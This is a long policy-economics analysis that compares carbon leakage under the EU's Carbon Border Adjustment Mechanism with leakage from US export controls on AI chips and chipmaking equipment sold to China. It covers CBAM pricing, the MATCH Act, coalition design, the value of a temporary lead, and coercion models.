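The import charge doesn't help a European steelworks that sells to Egypt, where its rivals may pay nothing for carbon. A full BCA therefore adds an export rebate, which refunds the €160 when the steel leaves the EU. If each plant gets back exactly what it paid, it saves nothing by cutting the emissions from its exported steel. A fixed refund per tonne of steel keeps the incentive, because a plant that avoids a tonne of carbon dioxide still saves €80. The EU has adopted only the import charge. *Designing Effective Carbon Border Adjustment with Minimal Information Requirements* (Campolmi, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) notes that people long regarded such charges and rebates as incompatible with World Trade Organization rules.

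Neither the charge nor the rebate does much about the fuel-price channel. European steelworks still burn less coal, which makes coal cheaper for Chinese steelworks that sell to Chinese builders, and the charge doesn't apply to their steel because it never enters the EU. This is true of nearly all Chinese steel. The flat steel that China sends to the EU under the present charge is only 0.8% of what it produces, according to *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder 2026), published by the climate think tank Sandbag.

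### The EU mechanism in late 2026

The EU's version is the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), which covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have owed money under it since 1 January 2026, but nobody has paid yet because certificate sales start on 1 February 2027 (Silva 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). Each certificate covers one tonne of carbon dioxide, and its price follows the average auction price of EU emissions permits. The price was €75.36 for the first quarter (European Commission, *Price of CBAM certificates*) and €82.32 for the third (Crane 2026, *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*).

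The charge is much lower than the simple formula implies, because European steelworks still get most of their permits free and the EU gives imports a matching discount. The European Fastener Distributor Association gives the calculation for one tonne of a product:

Charge = [emissions − (benchmark × free share)] × certificate price − carbon costs paid abroad

The benchmark represents the emissions of efficient European plants. EUROMETAL's *EU Commission finalizes CBAM benchmarks, default values ahead of January 2026 launch* gives a benchmark of 1.370 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel for hot-rolled coil from a blast furnace. The free share falls from 97.5% in 2026 to zero in 2034. The table applies this schedule to a tonne of coil with two tonnes of emissions and no foreign carbon price, and holds the benchmark and the price of €82.32 constant.

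| Year of import | Free share | Charge per tonne of steel |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | €55 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | €107 |
| 2034 | 0% | €165 |

The carbon price will probably rise too. In *Navigating the European Union’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism*, Riddell and Bonnet (2026) cite forecasts of €150–200 by 2034, which would raise the last figure to €300–400.

An importer without verified emissions data has to use a default value, which the EU deliberately sets high and marks up by a further 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028 for most goods. OPIS's *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote* reports that in December 2025 an Italian buyer agreed to pay about €430 a tonne for Indian coil that would face a charge of €270 on default values. At a certificate price of around €80, that charge implies emissions of between four and five tonnes per tonne of steel, about twice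 the world average for blast furnaces. Verification also costs money, and Neder calculates that a company exporting less than 550 tonnes of flat steel a year may do better with the default in 2026.

Benchmarks can also favor a higher-emission producer over a cleaner one. Under the blast-furnace benchmark, importers would at first have owed nothing on steel made with natural gas, while owing something on cleaner steel made from scrap. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025) therefore created a separate, lower benchmark for gas-based steel.

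Haas (2026) reports in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* that in November 2026 the Commission set the rules for deducting foreign carbon prices and explicitly recognised Turkey's emissions trading system. Neder expects the deduction for Chinese exporters to be very small, because China gives its companies many permits for free.

On 1 December, the EU's member states and Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the charge from January 2028 to 417 "downstream" products, which are made largely of steel or aluminium. Without the extension, a foreign manufacturer can avoid the charge by turning its steel into simple parts before shipping. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) lists three tests for including a product. Carbon must account for at least 5% of the product's cost, imports must supply at least 10% of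 the EU market, and production must emit at least 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The extension would raise the annual value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion.

The deal would also let the EU suspend the charge if import prices stay 62% above their five-year average for six months, according to Silva (2026) in *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*. Both institutions still have to adopt the deal formally.

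### How much leakage a border charge prevents

Nearly all the evidence comes from models, because the charge has only just come into force. Branger and Quirion found that border adjustment lowers the leakage rate by about 6 percentage points, and Chen and colleagues found 7.85 points. Their average leakage rates were 14% and 27% respectively, so border adjustment removes roughly 30–45% of the leakage. This share is approximate because the averages combine very different studies.

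*The global effects of carbon border adjustment mechanisms* (Clausing, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar result with much more detailed data. It models world trade in steel and aluminium using records from 892 steelworks and 153 aluminium smelters. When the EU and the United Kingdom tax carbon without a border charge, emissions rise in other countries. Adding the charge cuts that increase by about a third. It also reduces regulated producers' losses of profit from the carbon tax by up to 15%.

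One reason the charge doesn't stop more leakage is that foreign producers respond by selling less steel in Europe and more elsewhere. Prices then fall in countries without a carbon tax, and buyers there use more steel. Clausing and colleagues assume a stricter charge than the one now in force, with no free permits and with emissions from electricity included, so the actual effect in 2026 is probably smaller than they estimate.

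Reshuffling is another weakness. A Chinese exporter can send the EU steel from its cleanest plants and sell the rest at home. Neder estimates that Chinese exporters would owe €1,385 million a year under the full charge if their goods had average Chinese emissions, but only €303 million if China reserved its cleanest products for the EU. With enough scrap added, one modern plant that can make a million tonnes of low-carbon steel a year could supply almost all the flat steel that China sells to the EU. If China would have built that plant anyway, the EU's charge falls by 78% and world emissions don't change. The December deal gives the Commission more power to act against reshuffling, but the published summaries don't explain how it would prove that a company had done it.

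Campolmi and colleagues are less optimistic about the current design. They modelled 131 manufacturing sectors, many more than in earlier studies such as Ambec and colleagues (2024), and simulated raising the EU's carbon price from $15 to $105.

| Border measure | Cut in world emissions | Effect on EU welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85% | −$25 billion |
| Present EU charge, few sectors | 0.87% | About the same |
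| Tariff that restores earlier imports | 0.97% | Loss almost halved |
| The same tariff plus export subsidies | 1.28% | −$4 billion |
| Ideal carbon charge on all sectors | 1.43% | Gain |

This is consistent with Clausing and colleagues. A charge can remove a third of the leakage in steel and aluminium but reduce leakage very little across all of manufacturing, because most sectors pay no charge.

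The third and fourth rows show the alternative that Campolmi and colleagues propose. For the average sector in their model, the higher carbon price raises EU imports by 11%. They would set each product's tariff at the level that brings imports back to where they were, which is only 1.3% on average. To set these tariffs, the EU would need its own producers' share of the home market and estimates of how strongly importers, foreign suppliers and its own factories respond to prices. It wouldn't need to know how much carbon any foreign plant emits. The drawback is that a clean foreign plant pays the same tariff as a dirty one.

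The gap between the third and fourth rows is the most useful result for chips. Most leakage in this model occurs when European companies lose customers in other countries, and an import charge can't prevent that.

Free permits can protect steelmakers in export markets as well as at home. At the third-quarter price, a steelworks that receives 1.34 free permits for each tonne of steel gets the equivalent of €110, whether it sells that tonne in Germany or in Egypt. But free permits also keep steel cheap, so builders have little reason to use less of it, and the government gives up the money it could have raised by selling the permits. Replacing free permits with the border charge strengthens the price signal within the EU but leaves its exporters with somewhat less protection abroad.

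The EU is making this change slowly. In November 2026 EU negotiators agreed to give industry about 120 million more free permits by 2030, worth over €10 billion (EUbusiness, *EU institutions agree new rules for free carbon allowances*, 2026). This will particularly benefit ceramics makers, whom the border charge doesn't cover. In *EU ETS amendments*, Neder (2026) criticises the Commission's broader July proposals for also increasing free permits and lowering the system's ambition.

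### Why the remedy does not transfer directly

The EU can put a carbon charge on foreign steel because the steel has to cross its border to reach a European customer. When a Japanese company sells an etching machine to a factory in Shanghai instead of an American one, the machine never enters the United States, so American customs officers can't charge for it.

The closest carbon case to leakage from chip controls is a European steelworks that loses its Egyptian customer to a foreign rival. Nearly all leakage from chip controls consists of export sales lost to foreign rivals in this way. The remedy for carbon leakage of this kind is an export rebate or subsidy, but helping American companies win back Chinese customers would defeat the purpose of the control.

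A BCA also leaves trade open and makes domestic and foreign producers pay the same carbon cost. But a Shanghai factory that can't get an American machine at any price would still buy a Japanese one with a 20% surcharge. Matching the American restriction means blocking the Japanese sale too, which only a government with power over the Japanese company can do.

The following comparison of possible substitutes is an inference from the two literatures.

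| Measure | Route it could close | Who pays most |
|---|---|---|
| Extraterritorial rule | Sales by foreign companies that rely on American technology | Those companies, and later the American suppliers they drop |
| Import limit on Chinese chips | None directly | American buyers |
| Compensation for exporters | None if American companies receive it; backfilling if foreign ones give up sales in return | Taxpayers |
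| Surcharge and volume cap on H200 sales | None directly; legal sales reduce demand for substitutes | Nvidia and Chinese buyers |
| Allied alignment | Sales by allied companies | Allied toolmakers |

### Extraterritorial rules and import limits

The foreign direct product rule is the closest counterpart to a BCA, because it applies to the foreign product that would replace the American one. The EU can make a foreign steelmaker pay because the company wants to sell in Europe, but only for the steel it sends there. Riddell and Bonnet calculate that Vietnam sends about 20% of its steel exports to the EU, so the charge doesn't apply to the other 80%. The American rule, however, can cover everything a foreign toolmaker sells to China, provided that its machines depend on American technology.

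Toolmakers can end that dependence, whereas Europe will remain a large market for steel. Suppose a Japanese toolmaker earns $200 million a year in China and would have to spend $600 million to replace the American parts in its machines. It loses less by obeying if it expects the rule to last two years, but if it expects ten, it redesigns the machine, and the United States loses both its control over the machines and its sales of the parts. The rule therefore works best for technology that is slow or expensive to replace.

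An import limit on Chinese chips resembles a BCA most closely in form, since the United States would apply it to goods entering its own market. It would do little about leakage, because Huawei's accelerators go mainly to Chinese customers and the United States has few imports to stop. A limit on older chips might slowly reduce their makers' revenue, but many of these chips enter the United States inside cars and appliances. A limit on chips imported on their own would miss them, as the EU's charge on steel does not cover steel parts until 2028.

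### Compensation, and the January 2026 policy on H200 sales

Paying American toolmakers for lost Chinese sales would protect their research budgets but would not reduce what China can buy. Paying foreign toolmakers could reduce leakage if they gave up sales in return. ASML and Tokyo Electron sold about $4.2 billion of equipment in 2024 to Chinese companies on American restriction lists. Compensating them for the lost profit, at an assumed margin of 30%, would cost about $1.3 billion a year, less than the roughly €2 billion a year that the EU's extra free permits are worth.

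The payment would have to reflect what each company would have sold, which nobody can observe and which the company has an incentive to exaggerate. The American government would also be paying companies that answer to allied governments, so it would need those governments' agreement anyway.

The January 2026 policy instead allowed some sales with conditions. The government reviewed H200 licences case by case, imposed a 25% surcharge, and capped sales to China at half of what American customers buy. It collects the surcharge as an import duty, because the chips come from Taiwan and pass through the United States for testing before they go to China. The surcharge is therefore literally a border charge, although it applies to American-designed goods bound for the target country.

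The surcharge and the cap affect leakage differently from the sales themselves. If an H200 costs $30,000, a Chinese rival has to offer the same performance for less. If Nvidia passes on the whole surcharge, the rival can charge up to $37,500. The higher price gives back part of the advantage that a Chinese chipmaker loses when the H200 becomes legal. If Nvidia absorbs the surcharge, its shareholders pay for it and the rival gains nothing.

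The cap matters more when demand is strong. Once all the H200s allowed have been sold, Chinese customers who still want chips have to turn to smugglers, rented chips or Huawei, much as they would under a ban. Because the cap depends on American purchases, it may also tighten in practice as American customers move to newer chips.

The conditions have mattered little so far. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under licence and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there last quarter. With no H200 sales, the surcharge raises no money and the cap restricts nothing. Washington still considers licences, but Beijing has told companies to avoid American accelerators. A seller can't use moderate prices to discourage substitutes if the buyer's government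 already favours them.

### The MATCH Act

According to Faisal, the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. An earlier draft would have banned servicing of restricted machines in China, but the negotiated version would let companies apply for American permission to service them.

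Servicing is important because it affects machines already in China. A toolmaker that withholds engineers and spare parts can reduce the output of a machine it sold years ago, whereas the EU can't charge for steel that arrived before its border charge existed. Withholding servicing would therefore undo some of the benefit China gained from its earlier stockpiling. The 150 days would allow more stockpiling, since Chinese factories would know roughly when sales might stop and could buy machines until then, as they did in 2023.

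The MATCH Act has not become law. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that legislators moved in July 2026 to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December. But *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 8 December 2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego has since said the act is too broad and might slip into 2027 if Congress can't amend it in time. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was travelling to Washington that week to argue against it. ASML gets about a fifth of its revenue from China.

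At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch objections. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that there was no leakage from Europe's existing controls, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). He may well be right if he meant that companies obey European law, but leakage in the economic sense also includes legal sales that replace American ones, even if most of ASML's sales don't.

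Like the EU's border charge, the MATCH Act gives other governments a reason to act first. A country that taxes carbon itself can keep money that its exporters would otherwise pay to the EU. Clausing and colleagues count this as one of the charge's main advantages, since the exporters pay the same total either way. A government that aligns with the MATCH Act keeps control over its own companies' licences, but it collects no revenue and its companies lose the sales.

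One of the other two bills, the Chip Security Act, would address leakage through smuggling, as the MATCH Act would address leakage through equipment. It would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad. Nvidia has meanwhile said it will require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for government audits.

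Such a rule could work like the EU's default values, under which an importer that can't prove its emissions pays as if they were high. If a data centre can't show where its chips are, BIS could treat them as diverted and refuse it new chips. The company with the information would then have to provide it, whereas investigators now have to find the missing chips themselves. The third bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also target remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

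### When a coalition can replace border measures

For carbon, Weisbach and colleagues found that a coalition needs border charges less if it includes the energy suppliers that respond most to price. If the suppliers outside the coalition barely respond to price, the coalition can tax fuel at extraction. That tax raises the world price of fuel, so a foreign steelworks pays more for its coal just as a European one does. Neither gains an advantage, so there is little for a border charge to correct.

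For chipmaking equipment, this means that a supplier's ability to increase its sales to China matters more than its size. Suppose American companies supply half of China's purchases of some machine, Japanese and European companies supply 20% each, and Chinese companies supply the remaining 10%. The Japanese companies can expand quickly, with an elasticity of 4. The European companies are slow (0.5), the Chinese companies are in between (1), and the demand elasticity is 1. These numbers are invented, but the supply formula then gives the leakage from a small cut:

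| Coalition | Leakage rate |
|---|---|
| United States alone | 50% |
| United States and Europe | 47% |
| United States and Japan | 17% |
| All three | 9% |

Although Japan and Europe have the same market share, adding Japan reduces leakage by 33 points and adding Europe reduces it by only 3. For a different machine, adding Europe could have the larger effect. An agreement with a few well-chosen allies for each type of equipment may therefore achieve more than a broad one, and fewer governments would have to accept losses.

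The allies might not need to adopt the full American control either. The tariff that Campolmi and colleagues propose only returns imports to their earlier level. The equivalent for equipment would be a promise to sell China no more of the controlled machines than before the American control. That would stop allied backfilling without reducing the allies' existing sales. Going by Bonnet and colleagues' estimates, the six other exporters would have given up $6.4 billion to $11.45 billion a year in extra sales. They would have to agree on a baseline, which would be difficult after several years of stockpiling, and China could still buy as much from them as before.

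The last 9% in the example comes from Chinese toolmakers, which no allied agreement can include. An agreement can only make their work harder by withholding the lenses, pumps and other parts they still import, and those parts may have their own foreign suppliers.

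## What changes when the good is strategic

The leakage rate counts every unit as equally harmful, no matter who receives it or when. That is nearly true for carbon dioxide, but AI chips are strategic goods, so governments care who has them. Bown and Wang (2024) connect this concern to the use of chips in weapons, surveillance and AI, and to the risk that a supplier will use trade dependence as a weapon.

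### Who ends up with the chip

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, so the climate gains nothing if a factory moves and its emissions don't change. But if an export control stops Nvidia from selling a chip in Shenzhen and Nvidia sells it in Lyon instead, the control has worked, even though the world has just as many chips.

A sale to an ally can even help if the aim is a lead over China. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman 2024, *Sabotage as Industrial Policy*). Suppose that without a control the United States and its allies would have 600 units of computing power and China would have 100, a lead of 6 to 1. If a control keeps 20 of those units from China, the lead grows to 7.5 to 1 when nobody else gets them and to 7.75 to 1 when an ally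 buys them.

A country can also benefit from chips it doesn't have. Chinese companies can rent chips abroad. They can also download a model trained in France, if its developer publishes it, or train their own model on its answers. None of this shows up in a count of the chips that reach China.

Counting chips by country can also overstate the strategic harm, because it treats a chip in a Chinese supermarket's data centre like one in a military laboratory. Officials use nationality largely because it is much easier to check where a buyer has its headquarters than what the buyer computes.

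### A buyer that wants independence

An Egyptian steelworks that gains orders from Europe expands when steel is expensive and cuts back when it is cheap. The Chinese government, however, wants a domestic chip industry for its own sake and may pay far more than the market price to get one.

Allen's CSIS report traces this aim to a 2006 science plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. The 2015 roadmap even set a goal of making extreme ultraviolet lithography machines in China before 2030. The ZTE case in 2018 added urgency, and the central government told local governments to "do everything in their power" for the industry. In 2021, before the broad American controls, the toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support.

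A buyer who will pay almost any price has a demand elasticity near zero, which raises leakage. In the earlier example of slow rivals with a fifth of the market, leakage from a small cut rises from 9% to 33% if demand elasticity falls from 1 to 0.2, and to 67% if it falls to 0.05.

Chips that China would have made anyway aren't leakage. They also reduce what the controls withhold, because Chinese customers would have bought fewer American chips as domestic ones improved. If Beijing was always going to replace foreign chips, the controls are less responsible for China's chip industry, and they also deny China fewer chips in later years.

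Allen replies that wanting independence is not the same as achieving it. China came to dominate solar cells without any American controls on the equipment for making them, and Tesla's Shanghai factory helped build up the Chinese suppliers that now serve its competitors. In September 2024, Bernstein Research expected China to beat its 2025 targets for chip design and manufacturing but possibly miss those for equipment and materials. Allen concludes that the difficulty of the technology predicts Chinese progress better than the strictness of the controls does. If that is right, China's willingness to pay matters most where money can buy progress, which has not yet been true of advanced lithography.

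China can also retaliate. A foreign steelworks that wins orders because of Europe's carbon price has no reason to retaliate, although a border charge might provoke its government. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these minerals in chips and military equipment, and China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

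China suspended the ban for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension until 27 January 2027. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times reports in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) that a related ban on dual-use exports to American military users remains in force.

The extension came about a week after the United States issued its rule on rented computing. China's foreign ministry had called that rule "typical economic coercion", as 蔺 (2026) reports in *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*, and the commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. Beijing could have retaliated by letting the suspension expire. The Straits Times suggests that Xi Jinping wants stable relations with Washington before a leadership congress in 2027. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told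 the newspaper that Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American chip measure goes further.

Retaliation isn't leakage, because it doesn't bring China any chips. It makes the control more harmful to the United States and may persuade Washington to weaken it. Chinese mineral controls helped push the United States to back down in the 2025 trade war, according to the same article.

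China's mineral ban could leak too. It applies only to exports to the United States, so a trader in a third country could buy Chinese gallium and resell it to an American company.

### What a temporary lead is worth

Warming depends mainly on the total amount of carbon dioxide people have emitted. A tonne emitted in 2031 instead of 2026 does almost the same damage in the long run, although the delay gives people a little more time to adapt. But a government may impose export controls just to keep a rival behind for a few years. At the height of the Cold War, American officials used controls to preserve lead time over the Soviet Union, according to a history by Mario Daniels and John Krige that Phenomenal World (2023) discusses.

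Suppose a control withholds 100 units of computing power a year, and leakage grows as rival suppliers expand.

| Year | Leakage rate | Units denied that year | Units denied so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 25% | 75 | 165 |
| 3 | 40% | 60 | 225 |
| 4 | 60% | 40 | 265 |
| 5 | 75% | 25 | 290 |

Over five years, the control denies China 290 of the 500 units, so average leakage is 42%. The first three years account for more than three-quarters of those 290 units. If China would otherwise have bought 100 units a year, the 210 units it has after five years are what it would have had after 2.1 years without the control, so it is 2.9 years behind.

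If the same leakage rates came in reverse order, starting at 75% and ending at 10%, the total would still be 290. A climate policy with either pattern would prevent about the same amount of warming. But the order matters a great deal for a chip control, because after two years China would be missing only 65 units instead of 165.

There is some evidence of early setbacks. Allen finds that American controls reversed Chinese progress in flash memory and smartphone chip design, but doesn't know how long the damage will last. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares the present controls with those on the Soviet bloc, cites reports of equipment shortages that caused severe bottlenecks and reduced the number of usable chips.

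The shortage eventually disappears if leakage keeps rising. Suppose each unit lasts five years and leakage is 100% from the sixth year on. By the end of the tenth year, all the units that the control kept from China would have worn out anyway, so China has as much computing power as it would have had without the control, and it may also have a stronger chip industry.

The value of the delay therefore depends on when computing power matters most. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* (2025), a brief from a policy research centre, treats this timing as central to the debate. If AI transforms the economy or warfare within two or three years, the control works when it is most needed. In the example, at the end of the third year China has only a quarter of the computing power it wanted. If the change takes a decade or more, China may become self-sufficient first, and American companies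 will have given up revenue for little benefit.

In a March 2025 brief, ICLE contrasts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who predicted extremely powerful AI by 2026–27, with the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who questions whether the controls can work over a longer period. AI has advanced quickly since then, which strengthens the case for early denial.

Even so, a lead is valuable only if the United States uses it. Chatham House argues that the AI race also depends on how quickly businesses and the public adopt the technology. If American companies have the best models for an extra year but few people use them, the economic gain is small. A government could use that year to strengthen its cyber defences or negotiate limits on dangerous systems, but the export control does neither by itself.

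### Small leaks and large training runs

Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little more warming. The climate may have tipping points, but leakage from one country's policy is rarely large enough to decide whether the world crosses one. By contrast, some uses of chips are impossible or very slow without a minimum number of them.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a control withholds 100,000 chips. A military laboratory needs 500 of them to adapt an existing model, while a company needs 50,000 in one connected system to train a leading one. At 5% leakage, 5,000 chips arrive, which is enough for ten such laboratories but too few for the company. At 40% leakage, the company still can't train its model, even if it gets every leaked chip. The control therefore has the same result at any leakage rate between 0.5% and 50%, stopping the company's training run but not the military project.

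In practice the threshold is less sharp. If the company already has 30,000 suitable chips, it needs only 20,000 more, so 20% leakage could be enough. Better algorithms can also lower the number it needs. Chatham House attributes DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data (text that other models generate) rather than to the most advanced chips. A company running a finished model for customers has no such minimum, because every extra chip lets it serve more of them.

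In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, so Chinese labs evidently had enough computing power to train models close to the frontier despite the controls. The claim that a large leak can't support frontier training is therefore plausible only for the very largest training runs.

The gap between American and Chinese models is smaller than the difference in computing power might suggest. The United States is estimated to have about 6 to 9 times as much computing power as China. If the largest Chinese training runs were smaller than the largest American ones by the same ratio, and leading labs quadrupled the computing power they used each year, China would be about 16–19 months behind. One likely reason the gap is smaller is that a Chinese lab can concentrate its chips on one model, so the national total is a poor guide to the size of its largest training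 run. Chinese labs have also made their training more efficient and may have learned from the answers of American models. Comparisons of released models also leave out any stronger ones that labs keep for their own use.

A small gap doesn't prove that the controls had no effect, because without them Chinese labs might have caught up or moved ahead. It also doesn't show what would happen if leakage fell. The Straits Times reports that the Institute for Progress had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%. Losing both would constrain Chinese labs much more than they have been so far.

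The effect would probably appear first in how often labs release models. Suppose a lab is three months behind on the day it releases a model. If it releases one every six months, it is nine months behind just before the next release. If a chip shortage doubles the interval to a year, as Moonshot reportedly fears, the gap reaches 15 months, even if each new model is still only three months behind at release.

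### When denial pays despite losses at home

An export control reduces domestic companies' sales, but it may still benefit the country as a whole. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024) model a dominant country that uses its exports as leverage. Every government first chooses taxes and subsidies for its own industries. The dominant country then makes demands of foreign companies and threatens to cut off supplies to any that refuse. A company gives in if complying costs it less than losing the supplies.

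For example, a company might earn $100 million a year with American inputs and $60 million without them. The United States can then demand concessions worth up to $40 million a year. If the company's government subsidises a domestic substitute that would let it earn $85 million without American inputs, the limit falls to $15 million. This gives other countries a reason to build substitutes, even ones worse than the American product.

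In the model, the dominant country's government cares about its companies' profits, its consumers and wider effects, which can include security. It may therefore accept lower profits in exchange for more power or safety. Bonnet and colleagues cite the model as an argument that export controls can be optimal even if they destroy value for domestic firms. The model fits the chip controls only loosely, because it deals with threats, which work best when nobody has to carry them out, and the United States is already withholding the chips.

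The model's most useful result for leakage is that a small alternative can greatly reduce a supplier's power. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) explain in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that the difference between controlling 95% and 85% of an input is disproportionately large. A standard formula for this kind of model shows why. If the dominant country supplies a share *h* of an input, and buyers can switch between suppliers with an elasticity of substitution *E*, losing that supply multiplies the input's cost by:

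(1 − h)^(−1/(E − 1))

The table uses an elasticity of 5.

| Share the dominant country supplies | Rise in cost if it stops |
|---|---|
| 99% | 216% |
| 95% | 111% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 85% | 61% |
| 50% | 19% |

The rise in cost falls by 138 percentage points as rivals grow from 1% to 10% of the market, but by only another 59 as they grow from 10% to 50%. The first few successful Chinese toolmakers may therefore weaken American leverage more than all those that follow, whereas each tonne of leaked carbon does the same damage.

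In the 2026 version of their theory paper, Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant country can gain by committing to limit its coercion, because other countries then have less reason to build substitutes. This strategy would be hard to apply to chips. Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls, and after several American reversals it has little reason to trust a promise of restraint.

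Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman ask whether the United States could gain economically from making foreign chip production less efficient, which they call sabotage. In their basic model, there are two countries, and buyers get each good from whichever makes it more cheaply. Suppose a chip costs $80 to make abroad and $100 in the United States. If sabotage raises the foreign cost to $90, Americans still import the chip but are worse off because they pay $10 more for it.

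If sabotage raises the foreign cost to $110, production moves to the United States. Americans pay $100, $20 more than at first. But the new production raises demand for American workers, so American wages rise relative to foreign ones and other imports become more affordable. The United States gains if this benefit exceeds the extra cost of making the chips at home.

In the simple version of the model, the break-even point depends on the share of imports in the economy and the trade elasticity. With the American import share of 7.7% and a trade elasticity of 4, sabotage is worthwhile only if making the good at home costs at most about 24% more. With an elasticity of 2, the limit is about 43%.

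In a fuller version of the model, with data on the chip industry, partial sabotage still lowers American real income and comprehensive sabotage still raises it. Leakage can therefore turn the economic gain from a control into a loss, whereas a climate policy with 50% leakage still achieves half its cut in emissions.

This result doesn't show that the present controls benefit the American economy. The chip estimate treats the whole rest of the world as one foreign country, which supplies 57% of the chips Americans use. China has only about 22% of the world market, according to an industry figure that Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman cite. Even if the controls stopped all Chinese production, much of it could move to Taiwan or South Korea. That would serve the security aim, but the United States would pay higher prices and gain little of the new production meant to offset them.

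The model also leaves out retaliation, the cost of enforcing the controls and learning by doing. It doesn't count security benefits either, so a control that lowers American income could still be worthwhile, but its supporters would need to argue that the added security is worth the lost income.

### What allies gain from denial

When Denmark avoids emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, every country benefits, though some benefit more than others. Each country is tempted to leave emissions cuts to the others, but all can gain from an agreement in which everyone makes them.

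Export controls create a similar temptation to free-ride. If the United States and Japan stop selling a machine to China, the Netherlands gets some of the security benefit even if its own companies keep selling. Those companies may also earn more because they have fewer competitors.

When the good is strategic, governments disagree about how much denial is worth. Suppose a Dutch control costs ASML $300 million a year in profit, and its security benefit is worth $1 billion a year to the United States and $100 million to the Netherlands. Together the two countries gain $800 million, but the Netherlands loses $200 million, so it has no reason to agree unless it gets something in return. These numbers are invented, but ASML did make 29% of its sales in China in 2023, which ICLE describes as a strong disincentive to further restrictions.

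Allies that feel more threatened by China may accept higher costs. Bonnet and colleagues attribute the fall in Taiwan's exports to China partly to Taiwan's political alignment with the United States. But Taiwan may also face the greatest risk of any ally from the policy. ICLE makes the speculative argument that the controls could reduce China's dependence on Taiwanese chips, so Chinese leaders might expect a war over the island to do China less harm.

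Changes in American policy make cooperation with allies harder. Chatham House argues that allies need a consistent position to follow. For example, a Dutch minister who asks ASML to give up Chinese customers has to explain why Nvidia is allowed to keep some of its Chinese customers.

One country that refuses to join can also do more damage to an export control than to a climate agreement. If one of three equal emitters backs out of an agreement to halve their emissions, the other two still achieve most of the planned cut, even after some leakage. But if three countries can each make all the machines that China wants and one keeps selling, China can still get every machine, and the other two give up their sales without reducing its supply.
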